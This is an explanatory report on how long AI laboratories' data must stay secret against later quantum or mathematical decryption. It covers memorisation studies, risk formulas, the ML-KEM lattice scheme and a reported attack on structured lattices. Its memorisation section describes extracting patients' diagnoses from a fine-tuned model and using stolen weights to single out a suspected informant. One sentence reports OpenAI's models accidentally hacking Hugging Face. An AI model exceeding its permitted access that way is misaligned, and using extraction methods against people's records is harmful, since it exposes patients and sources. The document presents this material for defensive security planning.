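Replacing a key that decrypts stored files doesn't protect copies that an adversary already has. Suppose an engineer sends an encrypted backup to another site and its AES key over a separate connection, and an adversary records both. The company can re-encrypt its own copy with a new key, but the old key will still open the adversary's copy. A decryption key must therefore stay secret for as long as any file encrypted with it remains sensitive.

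### Training methods and research notes

Shortland puts intellectual property and product designs at the top of his list of data with a long shelf life. At an AI laboratory these are largely training methods, such as how to filter data, which answers to reward in post-training and how to keep a long training run stable. They are arguably a laboratory's most durable commercial secret, because a thief can apply a method from 2026 to the data and chips of 2030, whereas weights from 2026 stay as they are. Research notes also record failed experiments, which a rival would otherwise have to pay to repeat.

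Trade-secret law sets no time limit on protection. Under the US definition in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3), information is a trade secret if its owner takes "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. An article in the National Law Review argues that a plan for moving to post-quantum encryption can be one of those measures. A company that ignored the risk might weaken its claim in court, though a lawsuit would be little use against a foreign intelligence agency.

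The law does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently, and in AI this happens quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, along with a paper describing how it had trained a model with similar abilities. Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them. The short gap between closed and open-weight models is weaker evidence that research secrets are short-lived, because a developer can catch up by using a different method or by learning from a rival's outputs.

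A secret method loses most of its value all at once, when somebody else finds or publishes it. If the chance of this is *r* each year, the chance that the method is still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Chance of rediscovery or publication each year | Still secret after 5 years | Still secret after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |

Nobody has measured *r*. For a method behind a famous advance, even 50 percent may be too low, because every rival is looking for it. Minor techniques may stay secret for longer because fewer people look for them or publish them, but each is worth less. Some will also become useless when developers change how they build models. Training methods probably stay valuable longer than weights, but most are unlikely to be worth much by the mid-2030s.

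A few research results stay sensitive much longer. An unpublished weakness in a cipher can stay valuable after people stop using the cipher, if anyone has kept recordings of messages it encrypted. AI laboratories also test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. If a test produced working instructions, they would probably still work in 2060, so the test results need much longer protection than the model itself.

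### Medical records and conversations

US health-privacy rules protect a patient's identifiable health information for 50 years after death. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains in *Health Information of Deceased Individuals* that this period balances surviving relatives' privacy against historians' need for old records. If a patient is 30 in 2026 and dies at 80, the protection lasts until 2126. Family history can stay protected even longer, because when a doctor writes a grandmother's illness in her grandchild's record, it becomes part of the grandchild's protected information (HHS, *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent's health information*).

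Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the rule, which applies to "covered entities". These are mainly healthcare providers, health insurers and the clearing houses that process claims. A company that handles records for a hospital usually has to protect them too, but the rule generally doesn't cover what people type into a consumer chatbot. An employer, a violent former partner or a foreign intelligence service could still use a chatbot conversation about an abortion to harm someone just as easily as a clinic's note about it, so the legal period is a reasonable guide even where it isn't binding.

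A conversation about someone's health can stay sensitive for decades after the model they talked to is obsolete. Suppose a woman of 25 asked GPT-4 about her HIV treatment in March 2023. The model's weights are now nearly worthless to a thief, but she still has HIV, and by 2036 she might hold a government post that makes her a target for blackmail. She can ask OpenAI to delete the conversation, but that won't delete a copy that an adversary recorded in transit.

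Most conversations are much less sensitive, and a request for a recipe doesn't need to stay secret. But the company has to choose the encryption before it knows what the user will type, so the simplest safe policy is to protect every conversation as if it were about the user's health.

An attacker with a slow quantum computer could read only a few users' connections, perhaps those of a minister or an exiled dissident. Copies of conversations that a company sends between its own data centres are more exposed, because a single key exchange may protect millions of them. A million conversations of 10 kilobytes each take up 10 gigabytes, which an attacker could store for ten years for $1.20, at $1 per terabyte per month.

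### Classified government data

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the main US rules on classification. An official who classifies information must normally set a date or event for declassifying it. If the official can't identify an earlier one, the period is 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough.

A separate rule automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value at the end of the year in which they turn 25. Agencies can exempt information in nine categories, including intelligence methods still in use, US code systems and active war plans. Most exempted records become public after 50 years. The names of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are exempt from that limit too, and agencies can request further exceptions. An agency needs a review panel's approval to keep anything secret beyond 75 years. For a document written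 in 2026, these limits fall at the end of 2051, 2076 and 2101.

By 2014, most national security agencies had permission to keep some information secret beyond 50 years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* (2014). Agencies can also write approved exemptions into their classification guides. According to a notice from ISOO (2025), this in effect applies the longer period when an official classifies the information, rather than as the 25-year limit approaches.

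These periods show how long the government wants to keep information secret, which is not always how long disclosure would do harm. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that an August 2026 Air Force notice described frequent overclassification. The last Venona translations were mainly of historical interest, and many documents written today will likewise be harmless well before 2051. But an AI company can't judge which ones, and an informant's name could still endanger the informant's family after that date.

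DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed in May 2026 to deploy their AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks. If an analyst asks a model to summarise a secret report, the question and the summary may need to stay secret for as long as the report. This traffic should travel over government networks with stricter encryption rules than the public internet, but foreign agencies would also want to record it most.

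Training a model on classified data creates a longer-lasting problem than letting it read a classified document. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon was planning in March 2026 to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data, which would embed intelligence such as surveillance reports in the models. The training would take place in accredited data centres, after tests with unclassified data. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had begun to deploy "military-tuned" models by September, though that phrase doesn't establish that they were trained on classified records.

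### What a model remembers of its training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. At each step, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. If a passage appears many times, or the model trains on it repeatedly, each token may become so likely after the previous ones that the model can reproduce the passage word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and they use the term extraction for getting the model to output the passage.

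Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested how much an outsider could extract from a model trained on medical notes. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, for three passes over 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes still identified the patients. The researchers chose patients whose records mentioned at least one of six sensitive matters: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV.

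They then asked the model to write notes about particular patients. When they supplied only facts such as age, occupation and marital status, passages of at least 30 tokens copied from the patient's real notes made up 4.8 percent of the text. They next supplied what an appointment reminder might contain: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor's name and the location. With these details, 95.9 percent of the generated notes contained at least one copied passage. Those notes drew on an average of 2.81 different real notes, so details of one appointment could reveal what the patient had said at others.

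The model might have guessed some diagnoses from a patient's age and sex. To check, the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. They measured how often the model ranked a patient with the diagnosis above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. With the appointment details, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV on patients in the training data. These scores were 0.29 and 0.32 higher than those for the unseen patients, which suggests that the model had learned facts about individuals.

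Some features of the experiment make the leak look worse than it would usually be. Standard phrases that doctors use for many patients made up 36 percent of the copied text. The scores also count only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis in question. The researchers did not give the model the further training that developers use to make a chatbot refuse such requests. But they could only send it prompts and read the answers, whereas a thief with the weights could also retrain it.

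Later training on other material doesn't reliably erase what a model has memorised. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 87 percent of the content models had memorised from medical texts remained after fine-tuning for new tasks. The researchers also recovered 3,192 pieces of protected health information from models they had fine-tuned on 10,000 hospital records.

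General-purpose models memorise a smaller share of their training data, but the measured share depends on the test. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of passages from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data. The usual test checks whether the model's single most likely continuation matches the next 50 tokens exactly, and 0.61 percent of the passages passed. When the researchers considered many likely continuations and allowed up to five small edits, the figure for the same weights rose to 2.57 percent, about four times as high. Someone who decrypts a recording in 2036 will have ten more years of such improvements, so a laboratory can't rely on today's tests to show that its weights are safe.

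Even so, weights are far from a complete copy of the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how likely Llama 3.1 70B was to produce passages from *The Da Vinci Code*. They used a later book by the same author to gauge how predictable his prose was without memorisation. They found evidence that the model had memorised 68.5 percent of the novel, but it was likely to reproduce only 12.3 percent word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. It had memorised almost nothing of another book, *Killer Instinct*.

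Passages that are too unlikely to extract may still be a risk, because someone with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to write any given sentence. An intelligence service that suspected that one of twenty officials was an informant could put each name into the same sentence and compare the probabilities. This would require only the weights and a list of suspects, though it might fail or point to the wrong person.

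### How long such weights must stay secret

If a model might have memorised sensitive data, its weights must stay secret for as long as that data. Let *M* be the time for which the model itself is worth stealing, and *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on be the secrecy lifetimes of the sensitive items in its training data. The secrecy lifetime of the weights, *W*, is then the longest of these:

*W* = max(*M*, *D*₁, *D*₂, …)

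Suppose a model is worth stealing for two years, but its developer trained it on some documents that must stay secret for 25 years and one that must stay secret for 50. The weights then need 50 years of protection, because the model may have memorised that last document. Under a similar rule in the executive order, an official who draws on several classified sources must give the new document the longest of their classification periods. The order doesn't mention model weights, but the reasoning fits them well. A developer might argue for a shorter period if it could show that the model had not memorised the most sensitive items, but current tests can't prove that.

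The best way to avoid having to protect a model's weights long-term is to keep sensitive records out of training and let the model read them when someone asks a question. The records and answers still need long-term protection. The Pentagon used AI models this way before it planned to train them on classified data. A hospital could do the same, though its model would learn less from past cases.

If a developer needs to train on private records, it can remove names and repeated text first. Repetition matters because doctors often copy passages from one note into the next. In the experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, 37.5 percent of the copied passages that revealed something specific to a patient appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. Removing names gives only limited protection, since a rare illness, a job and a small town may be enough to identify someone. Any backup or later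 version of the model could contain the same private information, so the developer has to protect every transfer of those weights, even after it stops using the model.

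## Combining the estimates into a decision

To decide how urgently to act, an organisation has to combine its estimate of the break date with two other numbers: how long its data must stay secret, and how long it will take to change its encryption. The mathematician Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, proposed the best-known way of doing this. Let *x* be the secrecy lifetime, *y* the time the migration takes and *z* the time until the break date. An adversary will be able to read some of the data too early if

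*x* + *y* > *z*

### Mosca's inequality on a timeline

Suppose today is year 0 and the organisation finishes its migration in year *y*. Until then, anyone who records its traffic can eventually decrypt it. A message sent in year *s* must stay secret until year *s* + *x*, but the adversary can read it from year *z*, so it is exposed too early if *s* + *x* > *z*. The last vulnerable message is sent in year *y*, and substituting *y* for *s* gives the inequality *x* + *y* > *z*.

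For example, suppose records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 6 years and a break is 12 years away. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 16 years, which is more than 12, so some records are at risk. These are the records the organisation sends between years 2 and 6, so a two-year migration would protect everything sent from now on. If the records had to stay secret for 20 years, even an instant migration would be too late for some of them, because recordings from the past eight years would still be sensitive when the break came.

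Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, warns that if the migration time *y* alone is greater than *z*, the organisation will still depend on the old cryptography when it fails. Attackers could then also read new traffic as it passes and forge signatures. He adds that rushing the migration is expensive and produces insecure systems, so an organisation can't safely leave it all to the last minute.

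One weakness of the inequality is that it treats *z* as a known date, although forecasts differ by more than a decade. According to *Quantum Horizon*, expert surveys centre on 2038 to 2040, while a projection from hardware progress centres on about 2052. Suppose an organisation will finish migrating in 2029 and its data must stay secret for 12 years after that, until 2041. It should worry if the surveys are right but not if the projection is.

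*A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) defends the inequality by arguing that nobody needs to know *z*, because any significant chance of a break within the secrecy lifetime is reason enough to migrate. That is a fair reason to start, but it doesn't help an organisation choose what to migrate first, since the argument gives the same answer for a 5 percent chance as for a 60 percent chance.

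The other weakness is that *x* has to be a single number, as if a secret kept its full value until a certain day and then lost all of it. Model weights lose value gradually. If their value halves every six months, 1 percent is left after 3.3 years and a millionth after ten. Either period could serve as the secrecy lifetime, depending on how small a remainder the laboratory is willing to ignore.

### Expected loss

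Both weaknesses go away if the organisation considers several possible break dates and weights each by its probability:

expected loss = *R* × V₀ × Σ *p*ᵢ *v*(*t*ᵢ)

*R* is the chance that an adversary has a complete recording, and V₀ is the harm that disclosure would do today. For each possible break date *t*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ is its probability and *v*(*t*ᵢ) is the share of that harm that disclosure could still do then. The sum of the products *p*ᵢ*v*(*t*ᵢ) is the expected exposure, as a percentage of V₀.

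The probabilities in the following example are illustrative. They include a 60 percent chance of a break within ten years, by either a quantum computer or a mathematical attack. That would be high for a quantum computer alone. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, cites the 2025 edition of the Global Risk Institute's survey, in which 26 experts put the chance of a quantum break at 28 to 49 percent. If a mathematical attack has an independent 20 percent chance, combining it with the upper survey figure gives 59 percent.

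| Break date | Probability | Weights, six-month half-life | Weights, two-year half-life | Records that keep their full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 years | 10% | 1.6% left | 35% left | 100% left |
| After 6 years | 25% | 0.02% left | 12.5% left | 100% left |
| After 10 years | 25% | 0.0001% left | 3.1% left | 100% left |
| Not within the period | 40% | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
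| **Expected exposure** | | **0.16%** | **7.4%** | **60%** |

The 60 percent figure for records is too low if they stay sensitive for longer than ten years, because a break in the encryption in year 15 would still do harm. For weights, leaving out the later years makes almost no difference.

Now suppose the early break, which has a 10 percent chance, would come in one year instead of three. The exposure of the records stays at 60 percent, and that of weights with a two-year half-life rises from 7.4 to 11 percent. But the exposure of weights with a six-month half-life rises about fifteenfold, from 0.16 to 2.5 percent. Two years is four half-lives, so these weights are worth 16 times as much if decrypted after one year as after three.

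Nearly all of the expected loss for short-lived secrets therefore comes from the earliest dates, even if a break then is unlikely. Adding a 1 percent chance of a break after one year would contribute 0.25 percent, more than all the dates in the original example combined. Nobody expects a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption that soon, so the risk to weights depends mainly on whether somebody finds a practical mathematical attack.

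This is also why a laboratory shouldn't take its estimates for the early years from a curve fitted to long-range forecasts. Shaw fits two curves to the survey's answers for ten and fifteen years, which give a 0.4 or 2.4 percent chance that a quantum computer will arrive within one year. The higher figure is implausible given today's machines. Combined with a six-month half-life, the curves give an expected exposure of 0.4 or 1.9 percent, most of which comes from years the experts were not asked about.

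### Ranking what a laboratory sends

The next table applies the same illustrative probabilities to a laboratory's data, assuming an adversary has recorded all of it. The rates of decline are rough assumptions based on the secrecy lifetimes estimated earlier.

| Rank | What the laboratory sends | Assumed decline in value | Exposure, early break after 3 years | Exposure, early break after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
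| 1 | Medical records, sensitive conversations, long-term classified data | None within ten years | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | Weights that may have memorised such data, or that run in long-lived equipment | None within ten years | Up to 60% | Up to 60% |
| 3 | Code that controls networks and storage | Halves every five years | 24% | 26% |
| 4 | Less famous training methods | 20% chance of rediscovery each year | 14% | 17% |
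| 5 | Ordinary weights, cautious estimate | Halves every two years | 7.4% | 11% |
| 6 | Training methods that every rival is looking for | 50% chance of rediscovery each year | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 7 | Ordinary weights, likelier estimate | Halves every six months | 0.16% | 2.5% |
| 8 | Access tokens replaced daily, public web text | Worthless within a day, or never secret | 0% | 0% |

A key that decrypts stored files belongs in the same row as the files.

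These percentages rank how well each secret keeps its value, and the laboratory still has to multiply them by the harm disclosure would do to get an expected loss. Weights worth $10 billion have an expected loss of about $16 million even in row 7. Records in row 1 would have the same expected loss if disclosing them did $27 million of harm. Very valuable weights can therefore deserve protection before a small set of medical records, despite the weights' low percentage.

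The chance that someone will record the traffic also matters. A cable that crosses several countries may deserve attention before one that runs between two buildings on the same site, even if the second carries more sensitive data.

### Where formal models differ

Researchers have recently published several models that turn such estimates into a score or a sum of money. They disagree about whether to add or multiply the factors. Grigaliūnas and Brūzgienė (2025), in *Towards a unified quantum risk assessment*, add weighted scores for timing, sensitivity and exposure. Rufino, Marcelino and Garcia (2026), in *A Formal Basis for Quantum Cryptographic Exposure Measurement under HNDL Threat*, object that an attacker needs both vulnerable encryption and access to the traffic, so if either is missing there is no risk, however high the other scores are.

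They are right about this. In Shaw's reconstruction of the additive score from its published equations, an asset that already uses ML-KEM, and so has nothing left to migrate, can still score 0.67 out of 1.

Rufino and colleagues calculate the probability of a compromise as

*P* = *H* × *A* / (*A* + *θ*)

*H* is the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still useful to an adversary. *A* combines the share of the organisation's encryption that is vulnerable with how easily outsiders can reach the traffic. *θ* compares how fast stolen data becomes useless with how fast attackers exploit it. This treats the attacker and the defender as being in a race, which suits a password, because the owner can change it after the theft, but not an HIV diagnosis. With *θ* set to 1, as in the paper's illustration, the probability for a fully vulnerable and accessible organisation is only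 *H*/2, which seems too low if its secrets are permanent.

Shaw goes further than the other models by putting ordinary theft and later decryption in the same unit, dollars lost for each year of delay:

cost of delay = *λ*V + *r* × *h* × *I*

The first term is the yearly rate of ordinary theft, *λ*, times the harm it would do, *V*. In the second term, *r* is the value of the new data the organisation sends each year, and *h* is the share an adversary can record. *I* is the chance that a quantum computer arrives while the data is still sensitive and before an ordinary thief has taken it. The last condition avoids counting the same loss twice.

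Shaw applied the formula to the public designs of four software systems. In MOSIP, a national identity platform, the packets that enrolment centres send in moved from sixth place to first once the ranking included later decryption. The estimated cost of delay was $10,000 a year from ordinary theft and about $801,000 a year from later decryption, because the packets must stay secret for 50 years. In a banking system whose records last 5 to 15 years, the order didn't change.

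In three of the four systems, adding the quantum risk changed the order less than a plausible disagreement between two analysts would. Shaw assumed the inputs instead of collecting them from the systems' operators, so the dollar figures are only examples. Uncertainty about the data's value and how much of it is new each year mattered far more than uncertainty about when a quantum computer will arrive. An organisation may therefore learn more from studying its own data than from another forecast of that date. However, Shaw's model treats data as fully sensitive until a fixed date, so it needs to let the data's value decline over time before a laboratory can use it for weights.

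Other models focus on when to start migrating. Gupta et al. simulated many possible break dates for a company whose data has a ten-year secrecy lifetime and whose migration takes six years. If the company started in 2026, an adversary could read its data for 37 percent of the secrecy lifetime on average. Starting in 2030 raised this to 54 percent.

Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, show that the best time to migrate depends on the probability of a break, and that their rule becomes Mosca's inequality when the dates are certain. Allowing three years for migration, they estimate that a US proposal to end the use of vulnerable cryptography by 2035 leaves an 18 percent risk for secrets that last 5 years and an 83 percent risk for those that last 30. The 18 percent is the probability of a quantum break by about 2043, which is hard to reconcile with the 51 to 70 percent within 15 years in the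 survey Shaw used. But the contrast between the two lifetimes doesn't depend on the exact forecast, and is a good reason not to give every system the same deadline.

### Whether present intrusions matter more

Peter Gutmann, who made fun of the quantum factoring records, also argues that security staff have bigger problems than quantum attacks. In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, he compares these attacks to Schwerer Gustav, a 1,350-ton German railway gun of the Second World War that needed thousands of men to get it into operation and wasn't ready in time for the attack on the Maginot line. The quantum computing researcher Rodney Van Meter, in his blog post *Bollocks* (2025), rejects Gutmann's view of progress in quantum computing but agrees with him about priorities.

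AI laboratories have urgent security problems. The security assessments reported in December rated OpenAI and Anthropic at a level that would not stop leading state hackers. In August, AI companies signed an open letter predicting that AI models would carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, OpenAI's models had accidentally hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

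The expected-loss calculation supports Gutmann for ordinary weights, because even a 5 percent chance of theft this year is about thirty times the 0.16 percent from later decryption. Later decryption is the larger risk for records that keep their full value, at 60 percent against the same 5 percent, as long as the chance that somebody is recording them is above one in twelve.

But the size of a risk shouldn't settle the order of work by itself, because some fixes take much less time than others. Shaw borrows a rule from factory scheduling and starts with the job that prevents the most loss per week of work. Suppose a team needs two weeks to change a key exchange and two years to improve its defences against intruders. Each year of delay costs $1 million for the key exchange and $20 million for the defences. Doing the key exchange first delays the defences by two weeks, which costs about $770,000.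 Doing it second delays it by two years, which costs $2 million, so the team should do the key exchange first even though it addresses the smaller risk.

In Shaw's simulations, ranking ordinary security work and post-quantum work in a single list gave losses 5 to 10 percent above the lowest possible. Finishing all of one kind before starting the other gave losses 27 to 150 percent above the lowest possible.

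Changing the key exchange is often a small job. In 2022, Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption for all the websites it serves, and by December 2026 this encryption protected 73 percent of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. A hybrid key exchange combines a classical and a post-quantum method so that an attacker must break both. Gupta and Rana count 2,336 extra bytes per connection for a common one, which is about a billionth of the size of a two-terabyte checkpoint.

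Suppose changing the key exchange on one link costs $200,000 in engineers' time. With an expected exposure of 0.16 percent, the change pays for itself if the link carries weights worth more than about $123 million. If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone is recording the link, that threshold rises to $1.2 billion, which is still less than some leading models cost to train. A laboratory should therefore make the change even on links that carry only ordinary weights, provided the work costs this little.

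A complete migration is much more expensive. The Quantum Insider's *The Financial Impact of Delaying PQC Migration* (2026) reports a US government estimate of $7.1 billion for civilian agencies between 2025 and 2035. The cost is high partly because some old hardware can't run the new algorithms. Gutmann's objection is stronger here. In *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, a reply to Gutmann on a cryptography mailing list, Farrell (2024) mostly agreed with him but thought hybrid key exchange was worth doing because a break, though very unlikely, would be so damaging. He wanted people to relax about signatures.

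That advice was reasonable in 2024, but the discoveries of December 2026 make waiting on signatures riskier, since the weaknesses may affect them too. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish migrating their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and to finish critical systems sooner, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. A laboratory without their inside knowledge can still change its key exchange first, then weigh the more expensive parts of the migration against its other security work.

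## Choosing the replacement encryption

Attackers will store traffic recorded after the switch to new encryption alongside their older recordings, so whatever replaces X25519 has to remain secure for as long as the data it protects stays sensitive. For a medical record, that can be more than a century. Most organisations will choose ML-KEM, which relies on a mathematical problem simple enough to work through by hand.

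### Sending one bit with noisy equations

An ordinary computer can quickly solve hundreds of exact equations in hundreds of unknowns. The usual method fails if the result given for each equation is slightly wrong. *What is lattice-based cryptography* (Naru News, 2026) shows this with two unknowns. Cryptographers call the problem of recovering the unknowns from these inexact equations "learning with errors".

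The following example uses it to send a single bit. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so any result outside the range 0 to 100 wraps around, like hours on a clock. The client chooses two small secret numbers, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. It then picks four random coefficients, works out the answers and changes each answer by one:

17*a* + 42*b* = 60 (the exact answer is 59)

65*a* + 8*b* = 52 (the exact answer is 53)

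The client publishes the coefficients with the altered answers, 60 and 52. An eavesdropper who solves these equations in the normal way gets *a* = 73 and *b* = 32, which is far from the secret.

To send the bit 1, the server chooses small secret numbers of its own, 1 and 2, and adds one copy of the first equation to two copies of the second. This gives coefficients of 46 and 58 and an answer of 63. The server adds small errors to all three, making them 47, 57 and 64. It then encodes the 1 by adding 50, about half the modulus, to the answer, a step it would skip for a 0. The answer becomes 114, which wraps around to 13, so the server sends 47, 57 and 13.

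The client knows *a* and *b*, so it can compute 47 × 2 + 57 × 3 = 265, which wraps around to 63. Subtracting 63 from 13 gives −50, or 51 after wrapping. That is close to 50, so the bit is 1. If the server had sent 64, the result would have been 1, which is close to 0, so the bit would have been 0. The errors shift the result slightly, but not enough to change which of the two values it is nearest to.

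An eavesdropper can't do the subtraction without *a* and *b*. This example has only 10,201 possible pairs, so a computer could try them all almost instantly. But ML-KEM-768, the most common version, has 768 secret numbers with five possible values each, so the number of combinations is 537 digits long.

A better attack uses the fact that the secret numbers and the errors are all small. The numbers 73 and 32 satisfy the published equations with no errors, and 2 and 3 satisfy them with errors of 1 and −1, but only the second solution consists entirely of small numbers. Finding it is equivalent to finding an unusually short arrow between points in a lattice, a regular pattern of points like the corners of floor tiles. In two dimensions, anyone can see the shortest arrow. For ML-KEM, the lattice has more than a thousand dimensions, and nobody has published a fast way to find the short arrow on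 any kind of computer.

### ML-KEM at full size

ML-KEM follows the same steps with a modulus of 3,329 and with polynomials in place of single numbers. Each polynomial has 256 coefficients, a number called the degree. The rank is the number of polynomials in the secret, which is 2, 3 or 4. The server's final polynomial hides one random bit in each coefficient, so the reply carries 256 bits. Both sides hash these bits to get the shared secret, and the rest of the TLS session continues as before.

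| Method | Rank | Secret numbers | Client sends | Server sends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 | | 1 on each side | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 64 bytes |
| ML-KEM-512 | 2 | 512 | 800 bytes | 768 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| ML-KEM-768 | 3 | 768 | 1,184 bytes | 1,088 bytes | 2,272 bytes |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 4 | 1,024 | 1,568 bytes | 1,568 bytes | 3,136 bytes |

The main drawback of lattice methods is the extra bytes they add. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, point out that these methods often take no more computing time than elliptic curves, and sometimes less.

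The polynomials make ML-KEM's messages much smaller than they would otherwise be. Multiplying by a polynomial is equivalent to multiplying by a 256 × 256 table of numbers in which every row is a shifted copy of the first with some signs changed. The polynomial's 256 coefficients therefore replace 65,536 independent numbers. Lattices with this kind of repeating pattern are called structured. FrodoKEM, a similar method that uses unstructured lattices, sends 19,336 bytes in its smallest version, according to a comparison by the team behind NTRU Prime, another lattice method.

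The pattern might also help an attacker. *Beyond LWE* (2026) places ML-KEM's problem between two extremes. The lattice is as structured as possible with a rank of one, where everything depends on a single polynomial, and has no structure left with a degree of one, where each polynomial is just a number. If the structured problem is hard, the unstructured one must be too, but the reverse may not be true. Until this autumn, nobody had gained much from the structure. In an evaluation of ML-KEM, the company PQShield (2026) concluded that attacks exploiting the structure did no better at ML-KEM's ranks than general attacks on lattices.

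### The NSA's list

CNSA 2.0 requires the largest standard version of each lattice method: ML-KEM-1024 for key establishment and ML-DSA-87 for signatures. The two methods use similar lattice problems. CNSA 2.0 specifies AES-256 for encrypting data and permits SHA-384 and SHA-512 as hash functions. It also allows two older signature methods, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. Their security depends only on hash functions.

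NIST sorts post-quantum methods into categories by comparing their strength with that of AES. Breaking ML-KEM-768 should take at least as much work as searching for an AES-192 key, and breaking ML-KEM-1024 at least as much as searching for an AES-256 key. ML-KEM-1024 therefore matches the strength of AES-256, which the NSA already requires.

The NSA also has to allow for attacks to improve while its equipment is in service. The same list covers information up to top secret, some of which must stay secret for 75 years, and a weapons system bought in 2027 may still be running in 2057. The wider margin of ML-KEM-1024 requires sending only 864 bytes more than ML-KEM-768, so an AI laboratory should use the larger version too if its equipment supports it.

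### Anthropic's attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results that an unreleased Claude model had discovered. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including versions of the problem on which ML-KEM is based. AI models also wrote proofs of the results in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

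The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its running time grows far more slowly than that of an exponential-time algorithm as the problem gets larger, but it can still be much slower on small problems. For example, one attack might take 2ⁿ steps and another 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)⁴. These formulas are invented to show the pattern and are not from Anthropic's paper.

| *n* | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
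|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps |
| 65,536 | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps | 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ steps | 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps |

Anthropic's algorithm outperforms older attacks only when the degree of the polynomials is large enough. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the degree at 256 in every version and increase security by raising the rank instead, so the degree never gets that large.

Anthropic had shown the results on 16 November to several outside cryptographers, who then formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group with others. The group has 21 members, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the group found even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. Some news stories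 gave this figure as a number of qubits. The new attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already impractical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a lattice specialist at MIT, said the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers at least as large as the Earth, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

The result still weakens the case for structured lattices. Cryptographers had expected that raising the degree would make the problem exponentially harder for a quantum computer, and they were wrong about some versions of it. A higher rank also doesn't completely rule out attacks of this kind. *Beyond LWE* cites a proof by Albrecht and Deo that a problem with rank *k* and modulus *q* can be converted into one with rank one and modulus *q*ᵏ. A good enough attack on the rank-one case, which is the most structured,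 could therefore work on higher ranks too. The review group expects somebody to improve the algorithm soon, and says the important question is whether the improvements make the real standards easier to break.

Anthropic drew a similar distinction in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). It said the main result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. It still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key methods available. It also looked for better attacks that run on ordinary computers and found none against any mainstream lattice method.

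Earlier this year, Daniel Simon, whose work in the 1990s helped inspire Shor's algorithm, announced a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is closely connected to learning with errors. If correct, it would have been much worse for lattice-based encryption than Anthropic's more limited result. But by 15 August three other researchers had proved that the algorithm could not work and that his argument could not be repaired, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Anthropic's result comes with machine-checked proofs, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way.

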